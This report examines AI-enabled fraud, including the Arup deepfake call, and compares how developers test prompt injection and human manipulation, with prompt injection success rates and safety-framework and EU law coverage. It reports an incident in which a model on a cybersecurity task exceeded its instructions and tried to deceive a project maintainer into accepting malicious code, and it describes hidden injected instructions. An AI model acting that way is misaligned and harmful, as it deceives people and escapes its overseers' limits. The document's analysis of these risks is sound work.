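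In the cases Verizon reports, criminals mostly used AI for help with familiar attacks. The typical attacker researched or used AI help with 15 known techniques, and less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malicious software used methods known to have been used at most once before.

AI's share of fraud is probably much larger than has been proven, because AI-written phishing is cheap, works well in experiments, and leaves little trace. Nobody has a sound estimate of how much larger it is.

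### The Arup video call

In January 2024, criminals used fake video to take HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) from Arup, a British engineering firm. The South China Morning Post reported that a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing at first, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024).

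The employee then joined a video call with what looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, and stopped doubting the request. Everyone else on the call was fake. Hong Kong police said the criminals had made the fakes from publicly available video and audio, according to Business Insider India. Over a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported that all the money was gone by the time police received a report on January 29.

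Arup said none of its internal systems were compromised, according to Dezeen's *Arup victim of multimillion-dollar deepfake video scam in Hong Kong*, so there was no sign of a software flaw to patch. The employee had become suspicious of an unusual email, as security courses teach, but made the mistake of settling that doubt on a call the criminals had arranged.

If the employee had hung up and called the chief financial officer back on a number from the company directory, the fraud would have failed, however good the fakes were. A payment system that required a second employee to make that call would have been safer, because the request for secrecy might have discouraged the first employee from checking. A check after the first of the 15 transfers could still have saved most of the money, or 93% of it if the transfers were equal.

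Losses on this scale are rare. In 2025, the FBI received 135 AI-related complaints about business email fraud, with total losses of $30 million, not much more than Arup alone lost. That was 1% of all reported losses from this kind of fraud, so calling back to verify a request would be worthwhile even without deepfakes.

### Prompt injection attacks outside the laboratory

There is no comparable total for prompt injection. The few documented cases include the phishing email Barracuda found, which hid text for an AI assistant, and the invoice with hidden payment instructions. Many of the better-known attacks, including those on ChatGPT and the Atlas browser, are demonstrations by researchers or the developer. The documented cases are too few to support an estimate of losses. By comparison, the FBI received more than 190,000 complaints about phishing and related impersonation in 2025.

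The difference is partly because the official categories predate AI agents. None of the FBI's 26 types of crime covers prompt injection. UK Finance's two categories do not fit neatly either, because if a hidden command made someone's agent send money, the account holder would not have been tricked into paying and no criminal would have logged in to make the payment.

The records for 2025 contain few cases, but good defenses are unlikely to be the reason. In one test, most attackers given a hundred tries got past Claude Opus 4.5, which was released late that year.

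Low exposure is a better explanation. In 2025, few people had an agent that could read all their messages and act on their accounts, and criminals already had profitable ways to deceive people directly. Agents have become much more widely available since September 2026, so incidents could increase even as models improve. If each attack were a tenth as likely to succeed, but a hundred times as many agents had access to accounts and attackers tried each agent as often as before, the number of successful attacks would increase tenfold.

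Poor detection probably matters most when attackers steal data. People usually notice missing savings, but someone whose assistant has sent a file to a stranger may see only a normal summary of their inbox. The assistant uses its owner's login, so an investigator could mistake the theft for ordinary activity. Sophos found that missing logs were among the most common problems in its cases, and some firewalls kept records for only 24 hours. The lack of reports is therefore reasonable evidence that thefts of money were rare in 2025, but weak evidence that thefts of data were.

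### What the records leave out

Victims choose whether to complain to the FBI, so a change in reporting can look like a change in crime. Complaints about phishing from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025. Such a large jump probably reflects changes in how people report phishing or how the FBI classifies it, as well as more phishing.

Changes in categories also affect the figures for break-ins. This year Verizon began counting pretexting as a separate method of entry. Without that change, the share for stolen logins would have fallen from 22% to 16%, rather than to 13%. Mandiant now separates live conversations from email phishing, which may explain some of the apparent decline in email phishing.

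Security companies mainly see incidents at the organizations that hire them. Sophos recorded a fourfold increase in attempted business email fraud, but suspects this was because its new hourly service made small investigations affordable. Security companies also sell protection against the threats they describe. UK Finance has a different interest, because its members have to refund victims. It wants technology and phone companies to share the cost, and emphasizes in its report that 66% of the scams in which victims make the payment begin online.

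The records also make it hard to tell whether protection is improving, because they contain no full count of failed attacks. UK Finance counts a case only when someone loses money. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, the fraud detection company BioCatch says scam attempts at nine British financial institutions rose 62% in 2025. UK Finance's count of cases in which victims made the payment rose 7%. If both figures applied to the same customers, the share of attempts that succeeded would have fallen by about a third (1.07 / 1.62 ≈ 0.66), even though losses rose. But the figures cover different sets of accounts, and BioCatch may have become better at detecting attempts.

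## What AI developers and governments test and require

Crime statistics have no category for prompt injection, but AI developers measure it in detail. They publish much less about how well people resist manipulation, so defenses for people may lag partly because they get less attention. System cards and safety frameworks help test this explanation. A system card reports the tests a company ran on a model, and a safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company looks for before a release and what it will do if it finds one.

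### What the system cards report

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on prompt injection. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat describes how it reported separate success rates for each setting, number of attempts and set of safeguards. In a coding setting, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended thinking on and no safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts worked. An attacker with 200 attempts got through 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. Customers can see from these figures that the same model is much more vulnerable as a desktop agent than as a coding assistant.

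Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 includes at least four tests of prompt injection, covering coding, computer use, web browsing and Gray Swan's collection of attacks. The coding test alone involved 8,000 attempts on each configuration of the model. The closest equivalent for manipulation of people is a test of whether the model can run an online influence campaign by itself. Anthropic ran the same kinds of test on Claude Sonnet 5. Its November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also covers both subjects, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The influence campaign test takes up about a page in one of the company's 2026 cards.

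Google DeepMind tests its models on people. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four areas of severe risk, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about 15 pages on manipulation, compared with 12 on weapons and 7 on cyberattacks.

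In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI rates the models on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and the ability to improve AI systems. It treats all three models as highly capable in the first two areas. It does not rate them on persuasion.

| Developer | Prompt injection | Manipulation of people |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Success rates by setting, number of attempts and safeguards | Simulated influence campaigns with no human targets |
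| Google DeepMind | Separate study of seven models, by number of queries | Conversations with human participants |
| OpenAI | Tests of attacks through tools, outside content and direct messages | Not one of the abilities it rates under its safety framework |

Some smaller developers also assess manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes it as one of three dangerous abilities, along with weapons and cyberattacks.

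### Simulated influence campaigns

Anthropic introduced its influence campaign test with Claude Mythos Preview. In the test, described in *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, the model gets the tools of a simulated social media platform and has to run a whole campaign while moderators and opposing accounts obstruct it. One of the two scenarios is a fake grassroots movement to discourage people from voting. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, with less of the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do.

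Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Opus 5 performed well below the level an autonomous operation would need, and that the finished model refused to take part. The refusal matters more for the public today because people can use only the finished model, but the helpful-only version's low performance will matter more if someone steals the model or finds a way around its training.

No human reads the posts in this test, so it measures how well a model can organize a campaign but not how well people would resist one. A model that opened accounts, avoided the moderators and posted for weeks would score well even if its posts wouldn't change anyone's vote. A model whose messages would persuade real voters could score badly because it mishandled the accounts.

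Google DeepMind's tests come closer, because they measure changes in what real people believe and do. Google DeepMind (2026) distinguishes "efficacy", how much the model changes people, from "propensity", how often it tries manipulative techniques. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model had some influence on beliefs and behavior in one-on-one conversations, but too little to reach the company's alert threshold, an early warning set below the level it considers critical. The model did reach the alert thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks. The company cautions that its tests may understate what the model can do and that criminals could use it on many people at once.

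These experiments compare models, so the participants' protection stays the same throughout. To measure how well people can be protected, a developer would have to vary that protection while using the same model, for example by warning half the participants in advance, as Orchinik and Rand did. The Argon report contains a similar imbalance. Its chapter on safeguards describes tests of whether they cover cyberattacks and weapons and whether they withstand jailbreaks in those areas, but it has no such section for manipulation.

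Much of the evidence on how AI influences people comes from a government body, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that AISI ran dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants over two years. It also describes an incident from the summer of 2026, when a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its instructions. To finish the task, it tried to deceive the human maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, though nobody had asked it to persuade anyone. Neither a prompt injection test nor a persuasion experiment would have been designed to detect this behavior.

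### Persuasion in the safety frameworks

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories. The company rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion in 2024, partly based on surveys of people's political opinions. The framework allowed the release only of models rated medium or lower.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced that version on April 15 and tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it excluded persuasion because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, through limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying,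 and through investigations of misuse. OpenAI also left persuasion off its new list of research categories, which includes less developed concerns such as models that deliberately underperform in tests.

OpenAI's reason follows from its definition of severe harm, but that definition excludes most of the harm in the crime records. All the internet crime reported to the FBI in 2025 cost victims $20.9 billion, about a tenth of the smallest sum that could count as severe. Fraud causes many separate losses, so a framework designed for catastrophes can exclude it even when the total is large.

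Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over OpenAI's updated framework. Some praised the company for publishing it voluntarily and for its clearer categories, while others criticized the removal of persuasion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz agreed that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion but thought OpenAI should still test for it. Mowshowitz saw no reason to stop watching for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, which was the old framework's highest threshold for persuasion.

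That objection is convincing about testing. The Model Spec and the misuse investigations may well protect people, but neither commits OpenAI to measuring persuasion before a release or to holding back a model that is too persuasive. OpenAI still used the same three categories for GPT-5.6 in 2026.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a critical threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). When Axios asked what the company was doing about the danger, a representative said it was tracking models' ability to manipulate people and had developed new evaluations, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

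Under the current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, so that severe harm becomes more likely. The framework calls this threshold exploratory and the research behind it nascent, and it does not quantify "substantially". The new version also raises the recommended protection against theft of such a model to the level recommended for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

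In its framework, Google DeepMind gives two reasons for not recommending stricter security: harm from manipulation would develop more slowly, and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. It does not specify which "social defenses" it has in mind. These could include bank delays and payee checks against fraud, but such measures do nothing about false beliefs that do not lead to a payment. They could also include security training and labels, but both have done little in trials.

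The April version also introduced lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. They cover weapons and the possible loss of human control over models, but not manipulation. A model that made fraud considerably more profitable without causing a catastrophe might therefore not reach any threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, considers it an improvement overall but notes that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

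Another clause allows Google DeepMind to decide that releasing a model adds little risk if rival models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer reasoned this way, the safeguards of the least careful developer would become the standard for all of them.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2, 2025. The ban applies only to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must materially distort someone's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The ban covers systems whose aim or effect is to distort behavior in this way, so a company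 can break it without intending the distortion. A second ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, again only if significant harm is likely.

The harm condition excludes a lot of manipulation. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a shopping assistant with a hidden aim got most readers to choose a sponsored e-book. It probably distorted their decisions, but an unwanted book is hardly significant harm. A chatbot that used the same methods to sell a ruinous investment could well be illegal. According to the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines, the ban also does not cover lawful persuasion, so a chatbot can argue openly for a policy or a product.

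A romance scam run by AI would meet every condition, but the scammer is already breaking the law and is often outside Europe. The ban is more likely to influence companies with European customers, which risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce the ban, and many countries were late in appointing them. No authority appears to have announced a fine for manipulation so far.

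The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to comply. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. By signing, OpenAI agreed to assess manipulation for European regulators a few months after it removed persuasion from its own framework.

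The code may also have affected what developers test. It describes harmful manipulation as working through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting, and Anthropic tests whether its models help malicious actors run influence campaigns using the same three methods. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2, 2026, so it is too early to say how strictly it will check these assessments.

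By contrast, the Act has general requirements for cybersecurity but never mentions prompt injection by name. In the text of the law, European lawmakers have paid at least as much attention to the manipulation of people as to the hijacking of agents.

### Duties to label AI

The EU AI Act's transparency duties began to apply on August 2, 2026. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognize it as AI-generated. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to give companies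 whose systems were already on the market until December 2, 2026 to add these marks to their output.

These duties could help against impersonation. A phone that could detect the mark in a cloned voice could warn the listener, although criminals can use software that adds no mark. But in the experiments described earlier, labels did little to make arguments less persuasive. Showing people the chatbot's instructions worked much better, though the Act does not require this.

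California has narrower rules. Since 2019, the state has banned using a bot that hides what it is to mislead someone into a purchase or a vote. A law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users they are talking with AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours. Both laws rely mainly on disclosure, like the European transparency duties.

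### Why agents get more testing

A hijacked agent damages the developer's own product. If Claude or ChatGPT sends a customer's files to a stranger, the customer knows which company to blame, so developers spend heavily to prevent it. OpenAI monitors for signs that GPT-6 Astra itself is misbehaving whenever external users run it with tools, and describes the computing cost as significant. But people who fall for an AI-written email rarely learn which model wrote it, so its developer seldom loses business.

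Developers may even profit when their products manipulate users. A shopping assistant earns its developer more if it sells more sponsored products, and so does a companion chatbot that users find hard to leave. A developer could still decide that users' trust is worth more in the long run, but it has less commercial reason to measure manipulation than prompt injection.

Tests on people are also slower. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, researchers need roughly

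16 × *σ*² / *δ*²

participants in each group, where *σ* is the typical spread of the answers and *δ* is the difference they want to detect. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a spread of 20 points, detecting a 2-point difference between two models takes about 1,600 people per model. Researchers have to recruit them, get ethical approval and debrief everyone afterwards.

However, slowness explains less than it seems to. Paying 3,200 people £12 an hour for half an hour would cost about £19,000, a small sum for a large AI company. Google DeepMind also runs such studies on new models, including the mid-priced Gemini 3.7 Flash.

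Time is a bigger obstacle to testing whether an effect lasts. The follow-up to the contest with elite debaters came about ten months later, and by then developers had replaced the models it tested.

A more serious obstacle is that manipulation is hard to define. A program can check whether an agent entered a blood pressure reading supplied by an attacker, but not whether a voter changed their mind for good reasons. Whoever applies terms such as "substantially" and "appreciably" has to decide what counts. Developers could still test whether a model gets people to hand over a password, pay a stranger or believe something false, since hardly anyone would call that fair persuasion.

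Nobody is responsible for the whole defense of people. When an AI agent has a weakness, its developer can fix it. Protection against a scam may depend on a phone company, a social network, a bank, an employer and the victim's family, and each can reasonably expect another to act. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework and Google DeepMind counts on social defenses, so both leave part of the work to others. Britain reduced this problem for bank transfers by making banks reimburse scam victims, but no comparable rule makes an AI developer pay when its model helps to deceive someone.

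### Protection that the tests miss

Developers do more to protect people than a count of their evaluations suggests. They ban accounts that run scams or propaganda, forbid some uses and train their models to refuse harmful requests. When Opus 5 refuses to run an influence campaign, it protects people who have never heard of Claude, and Anthropic can add that refusal to every copy it serves as quickly as a fix for prompt injection. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 gave fewer failed or borderline answers than its predecessor in long conversations about elections.

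Account bans and refusals give people real but partial protection. A banned scammer can open another account or switch to a downloadable model, whose use no developer can monitor. Refusals work best when a request is obviously harmful, but a scammer may ask only for a polite reminder about an invoice. Counts of banned accounts, like counts of blocked emails, also leave out those that nobody caught.

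Training a model not to manipulate its own users is more promising, because the developer controls both the model and the conversation. The developer could retrain the model, test the new version on volunteers, and publish any change in the volunteers' beliefs and choices alongside the prompt injection rates. Google DeepMind already has most of the method for this.
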